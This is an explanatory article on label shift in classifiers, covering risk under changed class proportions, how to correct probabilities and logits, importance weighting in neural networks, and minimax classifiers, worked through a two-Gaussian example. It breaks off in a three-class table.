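# Label shift and the worst-case risk of a classifier when class proportions are known, bounded or unknown

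## What label shift assumes and what it leaves unchanged

A classifier is a rule that uses measurements of a case to assign it to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A learning algorithm derives the rule from training data, which consists of past cases whose classes are already known. Textbook theory assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training data, but often they do not. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the term dataset shift for any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and classes in training and the one in use. Distribution shift is the more common name today.

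Label shift is a distribution shift in which the class proportions change but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which come from patients with the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. If lungs with and without pneumonia look the same on film as they did in August, the clinic only has to account for the new share of patients in each class. This makes label shift unusually tractable, because someone who knows the new shares can calculate the classifier's new error rate exactly, and someone who does not can still calculate how high it could go.

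Label shift has several other names. Prior probability shift is the oldest in common use, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also lists target shift and global drift. Medical researchers often call it prevalence shift.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Write x for the input (the measurements) and y for the class. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

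p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(y) gives the class proportions, p(x|y) the distribution of inputs within a class, p(x) the distribution of inputs over the whole population, and p(y|x) the probability of each class given the input. Label shift means that p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Lipton and colleagues also require every class in the target population to occur in the training data. This excludes a disease that no training patient had, because the training data has no examples from which to estimate its p(x|y).

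Covariate shift uses the other factorisation, p(x)p(y|x), and assumes that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues). Suppose a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits, and a public smoking ban then reduces the number of heavy smokers. The risk for a person with any given habit stays the same, so the model's predictions still hold for each individual.

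Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and class. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it formally as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same if the input causes the class, or a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays the same if the class causes the input. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe how hospitals in an international project may use slightly different grading scales, or annotators with different levels of experience, so the same scan can get different labels at different hospitals.

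*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that some situations satisfy the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift, and removes the ambiguity by requiring p(x|y) to change under covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces the overlap to problems where the input determines the class with certainty, so p(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and does not change with the class proportions. In these problems, a perfect classifier stays perfect whatever the proportions. The trouble label shift causes comes from inputs that more than one class can produce.

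### Why the direction of cause matters

The usual argument for label shift is causal, since probability theory alone gives no more reason to expect p(x|y) to stay fixed than p(y|x). *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism that turns causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. A disease causes symptoms, so p(symptoms|disease) describes a mechanism, and an epidemic that multiplies the number of patients is no reason to expect that mechanism to change. But p(disease|symptoms) depends on both the mechanism and the prevalence of the disease, which is why a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary August and much stronger evidence during an outbreak. The paper also gives the example of handwriting, where a person's intention to write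 a 7 causes the image of a 7.

Whether label shift is a reasonable model depends first on whether the class produces the features. Castro and colleagues suggest testing this by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If photographs of skin lesions are labelled by biopsy, editing a photograph would not change its label. The cancer caused the appearance, so label shift is a reasonable model. If a dermatologist labels the same photographs "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking at them, an edit could change the label, so the image is the cause.

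Developers often create label shift themselves by discarding examples of a common class so that a rare class makes up a larger part of the training set. Storkey notes that this is a prior probability shift by design, with a known size. The label shift assumption then holds by construction, as long as the developers choose which examples to drop by class alone.

In other settings, the causal argument gives only a presumption, which can fail. Suppose a new variant of a virus spreads faster and makes people less ill. The "infected" class grows, and the people in it now look more like the healthy. Disease still causes symptoms, but the variant has changed both how common the disease is and how it affects people. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, crediting Storkey with cases where two datasets correspond to different values of a common cause of class and features. Both changes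 can also occur without a new variant. If a clinic begins to test people with slight symptoms, it will find more infections, and milder ones.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such double changes aside in 2012 because they considered them rarer than the other shifts and, at the time, seemingly impossible to solve. The claim of rarity is doubtful. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) found no reason to believe it, and treats the combined case as label shift with an aggravating factor. There was more agreement about the difficulty. Castro and colleagues, who call a change in how a disease shows itself "manifestation shift", held that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about the form of the change. The rest of this section assumes that p(x|y) is constant; violations need a separate analysis.

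### The risk of a fixed classifier is linear in the class proportions

A loss function L(k, l) gives the penalty for predicting class l when the true class is k. Under 0-1 loss, the penalty is 1 for any wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier δ is its expected loss over the population, which under 0-1 loss is its error rate.

Now split the population by true class. Let π_k be the share of class k, and let R_k(δ) be the expected loss of δ on examples of class k alone. This is the class-conditional risk, and under 0-1 loss it is the error rate within the class. The law of total expectation gives

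R(π, δ) = Σ_k π_k R_k(δ)

Everything so far holds for any population. Under label shift, the class-conditional risks R_k(δ) also do not depend on the class proportions π. A fixed classifier's output depends on the class only through the input, so if the distribution of inputs within a class is unchanged, the distribution of outputs within that class is unchanged too. Lipton and colleagues prove this as the first lemma of their paper. The risk of a fixed classifier is therefore a linear function of the class proportions, with the class-conditional risks as coefficients. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, conclude that the classifier's highest possible risk under any class proportions is the largest of its class-conditional risks. This is because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, and it equals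 that value when the whole population belongs to the class with the highest risk.

The identity holds for any fixed classifier, whether it is a neural network, a decision tree or a doctor's rule of thumb, and however well it was trained. Using it requires the error rate on each class separately. With two classes, the risk plotted against the share of positives is a straight line, and the overall test error gives one point on that line but not its slope. Two classifiers with the same test error can therefore have very different risks after a shift.

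If a new classifier can be chosen for given proportions π, the best choice is the Bayes classifier. It gives each input x the label l with the lowest expected cost, which is the one that minimises Σ_k L(k, l) π_k p(x|k). Under 0-1 loss, this is the class with the largest π_k p(x|k). Because the rule depends on the proportions, a label shift generally changes which classifier is best. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, one for each class. As one class grows from half of the population to 80%, the best boundary between them moves towards the class that has become rarer.

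### A two-class example

In a similar example, suppose a test gives each person a single reading x. Readings among negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and readings among positives follow N(2,1). The loss is 0-1, and π now stands for the share of positives, which is 10% in the training population.

The Bayes classifier calls a reading positive when π p(x|positive) exceeds (1−π) p(x|negative). For these two distributions the logarithm of p(x|positive)/p(x|negative) is 2x − 2, so the condition becomes 2x − 2 > ln((1−π)/π), or

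x > 1 + ½ ln((1−π)/π)

At π = 0.10 the threshold is 2.10. A negative exceeds it with probability 0.018 (the false-alarm rate), and a positive falls below it with probability 0.539 (the miss rate). The overall error is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.539 = 0.070. Out of 1,000 people, 16 of the 900 negatives get a false alarm and 54 of the 100 positives go undetected.

It may seem odd that the best possible classifier misses more than half of the positives. Positives are rare in training, so missing them costs little overall, while a lower threshold would raise false alarms among nine times as many negatives. Gilet and colleagues describe the same tendency in practice: classifiers that learn from unbalanced data concentrate on the large classes and leave the small ones with a high class-conditional risk. The training population conceals the weakness and a label shift exposes it. By the linear identity,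 when the share of positives is π the error of this classifier is

0.018 + 0.521 π

The error is 0.279 if half of the people are positive and 0.539, worse than tossing a coin, if all of them are. A shift can also lower the error, to 0.044 when 5% are positive.

The example also shows how much the estimated share of positives depends on the assumption. A person with a reading of 2.10 has an even chance of being positive in the training population. If half of the population is positive, the same reading means a 90% chance, so p(y|x) has changed although neither bell curve has. Suppose an analyst has only unlabelled readings from the target population, and they form an equal mixture of the two curves. Under label shift, 50% of the people are positive. Under covariate shift, each reading keeps its old probability of being positive, and averaging those probabilities over the same target readings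 gives about 26%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* states that, under the conditions it studies, data alone cannot tell the two kinds of shift apart. In this example, labels for a few dozen target cases would probably show which assumption holds. Without them, the analyst has to argue from how the data arose.

### The lowest possible risk, and how a fixed classifier compares with it

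The Bayes risk V(π) is the risk of the Bayes classifier at proportions π, and hence the lowest risk that any classifier can reach there:

V(π) = min over δ of Σ_k π_k R_k(δ)

Each classifier contributes one linear function of π, and V takes the lowest of them at every point. A minimum of linear functions is always concave, which means that the graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. To see why, take proportions a and b, and a mixture π = λa + (1−λ)b with λ between 0 and 1. For any classifier δ, linearity gives

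R(π, δ) = λ R(a, δ) + (1−λ) R(b, δ) ≥ λ V(a) + (1−λ) V(b)

because no classifier does better than V(a) at a or better than V(b) at b. The inequality holds for every δ, so it holds for the best one, and V(π) ≥ λ V(a) + (1−λ) V(b).

If we keep the Bayes classifier for proportions π fixed while the population changes, its risk is linear in the new proportions. V is the lowest risk available, so with two classes this risk is a straight line that lies on or above the curve V and touches it at π, where the classifier is optimal. Where the curve is smooth, the line is its tangent, and the slope of V is the difference between the two class-conditional risks. With more classes the line becomes a plane, and Gilet and colleagues state this property by calling the vector of class-conditional risks a subgradient of V.

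Their own setting has features with finitely many values. If there are T possible inputs and K classes, there are only K^T classifiers, and V consists of finitely many flat pieces that meet at corners, where several lines touch it and none is the unique tangent. The readings in the two-class example are continuous, and there V is a smooth arch:

| Share of positives | Error of the classifier with threshold 2.10 | Bayes risk V(π) |
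|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.018 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 30% | 0.174 | 0.139 |
| 50% | 0.279 | 0.159 |
| 90% | 0.487 | 0.070 |
| 100% | 0.539 | 0 |

The gap between the two columns is the extra error from keeping the old classifier, which statisticians call regret. Because the line is tangent to the curve, the gap grows slowly at first. It is less than half a percentage point at 5% positives, which is hardly worth correcting, but 12 points at 50%. It is largest at 100%, where a rule that labels everyone positive would make no mistakes.

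A trained classifier is seldom exactly optimal for its training population. Its risk is still a straight line, but the line may lie strictly above V everywhere.

### What someone may know about the target proportions

How much of this is usable depends on what the person who deploys the classifier knows about the target population.

The new class proportions may be known, for example if a health agency's survey found a 30% share of positives, or if the developers created the shift by removing some examples of one class. The old classifier's error is then a single number, 0.174 in the example, and correcting for the new proportions would reduce it to 0.139.

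The class proportions may be known only within bounds. A doctor who cannot say what share of next winter's patients will have the disease may still be confident that it will be between 5% and 30%. Gilet and colleagues consider bounds of this kind, with a separate interval for each class, and see their main advantage as being that experts in a field can supply them. Since the risk of a fixed classifier is linear in the class proportions, its worst case is at one end of the interval. Between 5% and 30%, the error ranges from 0.044 to 0.174.

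If the class proportions are unknown, each class could have any share from 0 to 100%, and the only guarantee for the old classifier is that its risk won't exceed its largest class-conditional risk, 0.539. Unlabelled cases from the target population can narrow the range of possible shares if label shift holds. Otherwise, only the choice of classifier can be changed, and the minimax approach is to choose the one with the lowest worst-case risk.

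## Adjusting a classifier when the new class proportions are known

Suppose a classifier was trained on data with 10% positives, and a survey finds that 30% of the target population is positive. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) call this case "fixed label shift" in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*. It is the easiest case because the user knows everything that has changed. If the classifier's probabilities were correct for the training population, a short calculation makes them correct for the target population.

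### Correcting the predicted probabilities

Many classifiers output a probability for each class. Write p(k|x) for the probability of class k given input x in the training population and π_k for the training proportion of class k. A prime marks the same quantities in the target population. Bayes' theorem, applied once in each population, gives

p(x|k) = p(k|x) p(x) / π_k

p′(k|x) = π′_k p(x|k) / p′(x)

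The first line has no prime on p(x|k) because under label shift this distribution is the same in both populations. We can therefore substitute the first line into the second:

p′(k|x) = (π′_k / π_k) · p(k|x) · p(x)/p′(x)

The last factor compares how common the input x is in the two populations, which is usually hard to find out. But it takes the same value for every class, and the class probabilities have to sum to 1, so it cancels. With w_k = π′_k/π_k for the importance weight of class k, the result is

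p′(k|x) = w_k p(k|x) / Σ_j w_j p(j|x)

The user multiplies each class probability by its importance weight, then divides each product by the sum of the products. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive this formula and describe it as already well known. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class version and says it relaxes one of the most basic assumptions of machine-learning research, that training and test cases come from the same population.

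In the running example, the weights are 0.30/0.10 = 3 for positives and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for negatives. A person with a reading of 2.10 had a 50% chance of being positive in the training population. The correction raises this to 1.5/(1.5 + 0.39), or 79%. The calculation doesn't require knowing the two bell curves, so the formula is just as easy to use when x is an image with a million pixels.

### With two classes, only the threshold moves

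Dividing the formula for positives by the formula for negatives gives the correction in terms of odds:

p′(pos|x) / p′(neg|x) = (w_pos / w_neg) · p(pos|x) / p(neg|x)

The correction multiplies every case's odds of being positive by the same factor, here 3/0.78 = 3.86, so the ranking of cases does not change. The ROC curve, which plots the share of positives that a classifier detects against its false-alarm rate at every threshold, does not change either. Each of these rates is calculated within a single class, and label shift does not alter the distribution of scores within a class.

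The correction therefore only moves the classifier to a different point on the same curve. A user can keep the old probabilities and get the same decisions by calling a case positive when its old probability exceeds 20.6% instead of 50%. This lowers the threshold on the reading from 2.10 to 1.42.

At the new threshold, the false-alarm rate is 0.077 and the miss rate is 0.282. Per 1,000 people in the target population, the test now misses 77 fewer of the 300 positives and raises 42 more false alarms among the 700 negatives. The error drops from 0.174 to the Bayes risk, V(0.30) = 0.139. Knowing the exact class proportions therefore removes all the error that a better choice of classifier could. The remaining 139 mistakes per 1,000 people come from the overlap between the two bell curves, and only a better test would prevent them.

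With three or more classes the formula still holds, but the ranking of cases by their probability of belonging to a given class can change. Suppose one case has probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for classes 1, 2 and 3, and another has 60%, 0% and 40%. If class 3 becomes ten times as common relative to the other two, the first case's probability of belonging to class 1 stays at 50%, while the second's falls from 60% to 13%.

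### Correcting outputs, shifting logits or retraining

The most direct method is to apply the formula to the classifier's outputs. This takes no training data and almost no computing, but the outputs have to be calibrated, meaning that 30% of the cases given a 30% probability of belonging to a class do belong to it. They need not equal the true p(k|x). *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) shows for two classes that the best procedure is to calibrate the score on the training population first and then correct it for the new proportions. The correction works because the distribution of the score within each class also stays the same under label shift, so Bayes' theorem applies to the score as it does to x. If the score lacks some of the information in x, the corrected classifier is the best that can be built from that score, but its error will be above V.

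With more than two classes, the formula uses all the class probabilities, so calibrating only the top prediction is not enough. Among cases that receive the same full list of probabilities, each class must occur with the frequency given in the list. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls this canonical calibration.

A neural network usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to 1, which gives probabilities. Multiplying class k's probability by w_k has the same effect as adding ln w_k to its logit, so the network can predict the class with the highest value of logit plus ln w_k. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that with two classes this is again a change of threshold.

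Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, study the case where the target gives every class an equal share, so the logit shift amounts to subtracting ln π_k. They compare this with dividing each logit by a power of the class proportion, another popular remedy for rare classes. When the rare class has a negative logit and another class has a positive one, dividing by positive numbers cannot rank the rare class first, but subtracting ln π_k can.

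Shifting logits requires calibration, just as correcting probabilities does, and a good test score on the old population is not evidence of calibration. Suppose a network in the running example is overconfident and outputs log-odds twice as large as they should be. Doubling leaves log-odds of zero unchanged, so the network's threshold at 10% positives is still 2.10 and its error there is still 0.070. But when the user adds ln 3.86 = 1.35 to the inflated log-odds, the threshold moves only half as far as it should, to 1.76. The error at 30% positives is then 0.149, compared with 0.174 with no correction and 0.139 with the right one. Menon and colleagues multiply the shift by a constant τ, which the user can tune on held-out data, and τ = 2 would give this network the correct threshold.

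They also propose adding the offset to the logits in the loss function during training, so that the network learns adjusted scores. For convex problems they expect the same solution either way, while a neural network may reach a different local minimum. A network trained this way should not be corrected again afterwards. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) calls a second correction redundant, but by the formula above it would be harmful, since it would apply the weights twice.

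The remaining option is to retrain with weighted examples. Each training example of class k counts w_k times in the loss, so class k contributes π_k w_k = π′_k of the total weight, as it would in the target population. Developers can also get the new proportions by discarding or duplicating examples. For two classes, Elkan's theorem gives the factor by which to multiply the number of negatives, which here is 7/27. With 900 negatives and 100 positives, a developer would keep 233 negatives and all the positives. This discards two-thirds of the data, whereas weighting keeps all of it.

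Retraining requires the training data and has to be repeated whenever the proportions change, but it does not depend on the old model's calibration. When a model is too simple to fit the true boundary, such as a straight line where the boundary is curved, the weights can also influence where it makes errors in a way that a threshold cannot. Retraining has no further benefit when the old model already gives accurate probabilities. Elkan recommended against rebalancing for the standard methods of his day, arguing that it had little effect on Bayesian classifiers and on growing decision trees. He advised developers to train on the data as they are and compute the decisions from the probabilities.

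### Why weights can lose their effect in neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018) found further evidence against class weighting in deep networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

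This is probably because these networks can classify every training example correctly, which leaves no trade-off between classes for the weights to influence. Theory for linear models is consistent with this. When a line can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the line with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how they are weighted. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. But the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to class proportions.

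Later work has mostly supported this. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gave a formal theory of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments with small networks and again found that the effect of the weights faded, but L2 regularisation helped only when the training data were balanced. The 2024 survey reports that, on four image collections, correcting the outputs of networks trained with a reweighted loss adds about 4% to their balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally. This suggests that the weights did not have their full intended effect, because a second correction should then have overshot.

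Much of the other recent evidence concerns imbalanced training data, a related problem with the same remedies. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) treats the general benefit of tuning the threshold as already well supported. It cites a 2024 comparison, *Balancing the Scales*, in which adjusting the threshold worked more consistently than class weights or SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class.

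*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) recommends class weights over discarding examples for ensembles of decision trees, because weights raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. This result only partly supports using weights under label shift. The test cases had the original class proportions, so weights that worked as intended would have made the probabilities right for other proportions and wrong for these. The small change suggests that the weights had little effect. The correction formula predicts part of the damage from discarding examples, and a user who knows how many were discarded can undo that part.

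This evidence does not settle the question for the largest networks, because direct comparisons of the three methods at that scale seem to be scarce and BERT is small by current standards. A network that sees each training example only once or twice may never reach zero training error, in which case class weights could keep their effect. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), which deals with fine-tuning large pre-trained models, points out that correcting the outputs by logit adjustment assumes the same distribution within each class in training and in use. If a rare class has only a handful of training examples, what the network learns from them may not carry over to new cases, even if the population obeys label shift. Correcting calibrated outputs is still probably the better default, because it takes little compute and is reversible, and a developer can check the calibration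 on held-out data.

### What a wrong proportion costs

Surveys have errors, so the proportion the user enters will usually be somewhat off. In the running example, the true share of positives is 30%, and the table shows what happens when the user corrects for a different share.

| Share the user assumes | Threshold | Error at a true share of 30% | Excess over V(0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no correction) | 2.10 | 0.174 | 0.036 |
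| 20% | 1.69 | 0.145 | 0.007 |
| 25% | 1.55 | 0.140 | 0.002 |
| 30% | 1.42 | 0.139 | 0 |
| 35% | 1.31 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.221 | 0.082 |

Misjudging the class share by 5 percentage points adds less than 0.2 percentage points of error. The risk line of a classifier tuned to an assumed share is tangent to the curve V at that share, so for small mistakes the gap between them grows with the square of the mistake, here roughly 0.57 times that square. Where V consists of straight pieces, a small mistake adds no error unless it crosses a corner, and the added error then grows in proportion to the distance past the corner.

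Saerens and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal classes and tested it on populations where the first class made up between 10% and 90%. When the true share was 10%, correcting with the exact proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, and correcting with an estimate that averaged 18.1% raised it to 93.1%. When the true share was 90%, accuracy was 88.5% with no correction, 91.3% with an estimate of 80.9%, and 92.0% with the exact proportions.

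A large mistake in the assumed class proportions can make correcting the classifier worse than leaving it alone. In the running example, this happens when the user assumes more than about 57% positives. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume equal class proportions when they do not know the real ones. Here that assumption would give an error of 0.159, which is lower than the error without correction only because the true share of positives is far enough from 10%. If the share had stayed at 10%, the same threshold would have raised the error from 0.070 to 0.159.

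If labelled cases from the target population arrive one by one, the user can check whether the correction helps. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, keeps a running product and multiplies it, for each new case, by the corrected probability of the true class divided by the uncorrected probability. A person with a reading of 2.10 contributes 0.79/0.50, or about 1.6, if they turn out to be positive, and about 0.4 if they turn out to be negative. If the old probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The user must fix the correction before seeing the labels. A product above 20 is evidence that the corrected probabilities predict better than the old ones, but it does not prove label shift, because some other change in the population could have the same effect.

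### Precision is not linear in the class proportions

Users often care less about the overall error than about how far they can trust an alarm. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. For a classifier that detects a share d of the positives and raises false alarms on a share a of the negatives, it is

precision = π d / (π d + (1−π) a)

Label shift leaves d and a unchanged, but the number of flagged cases depends on the share of positives π, so π appears in the denominator of precision as well as the numerator. Precision is therefore not a weighted average of class-conditional quantities, and the linear identity for risk does not apply to it.

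The original rule, with its threshold of 2.10, detects 46% of positives and raises false alarms on 1.8% of negatives. When 10% of people are positive, 74% of those it flags are true positives. This share rises to 92% at 30% prevalence and falls to about 21% at 1%. In a population of 100,000 at 1% prevalence, the rule flags 461 of the 1,000 positives and 1,775 of the 99,000 negatives. The ROC curve does not show how the share of flagged people who are positive changes, because the curve is the same at every prevalence.

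Correcting for a share of 1% raises the threshold to 3.30. About two-thirds of flagged people are then true positives, but the test detects fewer than one positive in ten. The corrected rule's error is 0.0095, which is far below the uncorrected rule's 0.023 but hardly better than the 0.0100 of a rule that calls everyone negative. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the algorithm, because noise limits how low the error can go. When one class is very rare, they argue, even the best possible classifier may not appreciably beat one that always predicts the common class. If missing a positive is much worse than a false alarm, the user should weight missed positives more heavily in the loss function, which lowers both the threshold and the precision.

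For a fixed classifier, precision rises with the share of positives, so it is lowest at the smallest share the user considers possible. If that share is 5%, at least 57% of the people flagged by the original rule will be true positives. If the share could be arbitrarily close to zero, the precision could be too.

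## Worst-case risk when the class proportions are unknown

Correcting a classifier for new class proportions only works if the user has a figure to enter. Without one, each class could make up any share of the target population. Because risk is linear in the proportions, the worst case for a fixed classifier δ is then a population that consists entirely of the class with the highest class-conditional risk:

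max over π of R(π, δ) = max_k R_k(δ)

The worst-case risk of the old classifier in the running example is its miss rate, 0.539. A user can estimate this rate from labelled cases of the old population, without any data from the new one.

### The minimax classifier

A user who cannot learn the proportions can still choose the classifier. The minimax classifier is the one with the lowest worst-case risk:

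δ_M = argmin over δ of max_k R_k(δ)

The criterion comes from Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory in papers from 1939 onwards and in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald treated a statistical problem as a game in which nature picks the true state of the world and the statistician, without knowing the state, picks a decision rule and incurs the expected loss. James Berger's *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (1985) gives a textbook account. In classification, the true state is the class of the case, and the class proportions replace the prior distribution over states. The mathematics is the same, although a prior usually expresses what someone believes about a single unknown quantity, while class proportions are frequencies that a survey could measure.

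With two classes and 0-1 loss, the minimax classifier minimises the larger of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. *Minimax Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2007) calls this the natural aim for someone who knows neither the class frequencies nor the relative severity of the two errors. If the classifier outputs a score, the user can adjust the threshold until the two error rates match on labelled data. In the running example, both rates are 0.159 at a threshold of 1, halfway between the means of the two bell curves.

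### Why a Bayes classifier with equal risks is minimax

Equal error rates alone do not guarantee the lowest worst-case risk. Ignoring the reading and tossing a coin also gives equal error rates, but both are 0.5. Davenport and colleagues point out that many classifiers have equal error rates, and that the minimax classifier is the best of them. The threshold of 1 is the best because it also gives the Bayes classifier for a population that is half positive.

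Let δ* be the Bayes classifier for some proportions π*, and suppose its class-conditional risks all equal a constant c.

1. Any weighted average of the class-conditional risks of δ* is c. So its risk is c whatever the proportions, and in particular V(π*) = c.

2. Take any other classifier δ. Its largest class-conditional risk is at least as high as the average of its class-conditional risks with weights π*, and that average cannot be below the Bayes risk at π*:

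max_k R_k(δ) ≥ Σ_k π*_k R_k(δ) ≥ V(π*) = c

No classifier has a worst-case risk below c, so δ* is minimax.

3. At any other proportions π, the Bayes classifier does at least as well as δ*, so V(π) ≤ R(π, δ*) = c = V(π*). The Bayes risk is highest at π*, which makes π* the least favourable proportions.

In the running example, π* is 50% positives and c is 0.159, the top of the arch V. The minimax classifier's risk line is the horizontal tangent to V at that point. Statisticians call a rule with constant risk an equalizer rule. Hoff (2013) uses the same argument in *Minimax estimation* to find a minimax estimate of a proportion.

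The proof still works if some class-conditional risks are below c, as long as none is above V(π*). Suppose the test device sometimes breaks and shows an error code, and "broken" is a third class. A working device never shows this code, so a classifier can recognise the third class perfectly. A threshold of 1 for ordinary readings then gives risks of 0.159, 0.159 and 0. This classifier is minimax, and the least favourable proportions are 50%, 50% and 0%. Deliberately misclassifying 15.9% of the error codes would make all three risks equal without lowering the worst-case risk.

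### What full protection costs

The minimax classifier has an error of 0.159 at every share of positives, including the 10% in the training population, where the old classifier's error is 0.070. Guarding fully against a change in the share therefore adds 89 mistakes per 1,000 people if the share stays at 10%. Missed positives fall from 54 to 16, but false alarms rise from 16 to 143. Only 37% of the people the minimax classifier flags are actually positive, compared with 74% for the old classifier.

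In return, the worst-case error falls from 0.539 to 0.159. The minimax classifier has lower error than the old one whenever more than 27% of the population is positive, and higher error below that share. The choice therefore depends on whether a share above 27% is a serious possibility.

### Why the minimax classifier may need to toss a coin

The proof starts from a Bayes classifier with equal risks in every class, but such a classifier may not exist if each input must always get the same answer. For example, if a test gives everyone the same reading, the only two fixed rules are "always positive", which is wrong about every negative, and "always negative", which is wrong about every positive, so each has a worst-case risk of 1. Tossing a fair coin for each person gives an error rate of 0.5 in both classes, and therefore a worst-case risk of 0.5.

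The Bayes risk of this test is V(π) = min(π, 1−π), with a maximum of 0.5. This is the lowest error a user can guarantee when told the proportions before choosing a rule. A user who has to choose first can't do better, so in general

min over δ of max over π of R(π, δ) ≥ max over π of min over δ of R(π, δ) = max over π of V(π)

For the useless test, the left side is 1 if only fixed rules are allowed and 0.5 if the user may toss a coin. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the two sides are equal when a game has finitely many moves and both players may randomise over them.

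The effect of randomising can be seen by plotting each classifier as a point, with its false-alarm rate on one axis and its miss rate on the other. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, finds the minimax rule by growing a square from the origin until it touches the set of available points. The two fixed rules are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the square has to reach side 1 before it touches either. Choosing between them by coin toss, with different odds, gives the points on the straight line between them, which the square touches at (0.5, 0.5).

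Gilet and colleagues' 2021 paper on minimax classifiers allows only fixed rules, but it states that min-max equals max-min because the set of classifiers is finite, and cites the minimax theorem. The useless test is a counterexample, since it has only two fixed classifiers and its min-max is 1 while its max-min is 0.5. Their algorithm looks for the least favourable proportions and returns a fixed Bayes classifier for them, along with the Bayes risk at those proportions. That risk can be lower than the classifier's worst-case risk.

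The gap can be large even when the test is informative. Suppose the device in the running example reports only "low" for readings below 0.5, "medium" from 0.5 to 1.5 and "high" above 1.5. At 50% positives, a medium result is equally likely to come from either class, so either label is optimal. If the classifier labels every medium result positive, its false-alarm rate is 0.309 and its miss rate is 0.067. If it labels them all negative, the rates swap. The Bayes risk is 0.188 either way, but the worst-case risk is 0.309. Labelling each medium result by a fair coin toss makes both error rates 0.188. Because the Bayes risk at the least favourable proportions can understate the worst-case risk, a user can compute max_k R_k for the final classifier instead.

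The gap shrinks as the readings become finer, because fewer cases fall exactly on a tie. In the original example the readings are continuous, so ties have probability zero and the fixed threshold of 1 does as well as any randomised rule.

Gilet, Guyomard and colleagues later turned to randomised classifiers in *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* (2024). Their "almost-Bayesian randomized equalizer classifier" can be used on its own or added to a trained neural network or decision tree. Randomising solves the mathematical problem, but two patients with identical results may get different answers, which a clinic would find hard to justify. A more detailed measurement, if there is one, is probably a better way to break ties.

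### Balanced training has a different aim

People often protect rare classes by training on equal numbers of each class or by correcting a classifier's outputs for equal proportions. This minimises the average of the class-conditional risks, whereas the minimax classifier minimises the largest of them. In the running example, both approaches give a threshold of 1 because the two bell curves are mirror images and the two errors have the same loss.

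They differ when one class is harder to recognise than the others. Suppose the test has to separate negatives, mild cases and severe cases, whose readings follow N(0,1), N(2,1) and N(4,1). Mild cases are the hardest to recognise because the classifier can confuse them with either neighbouring class.

| Classifier | Thresholds | Error on negatives | Error on mild cases | Error on severe cases | Average error |
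|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier for equal classes | 1 and 3 | 0.159 | 0.317 | 0.159 | 0.212 |
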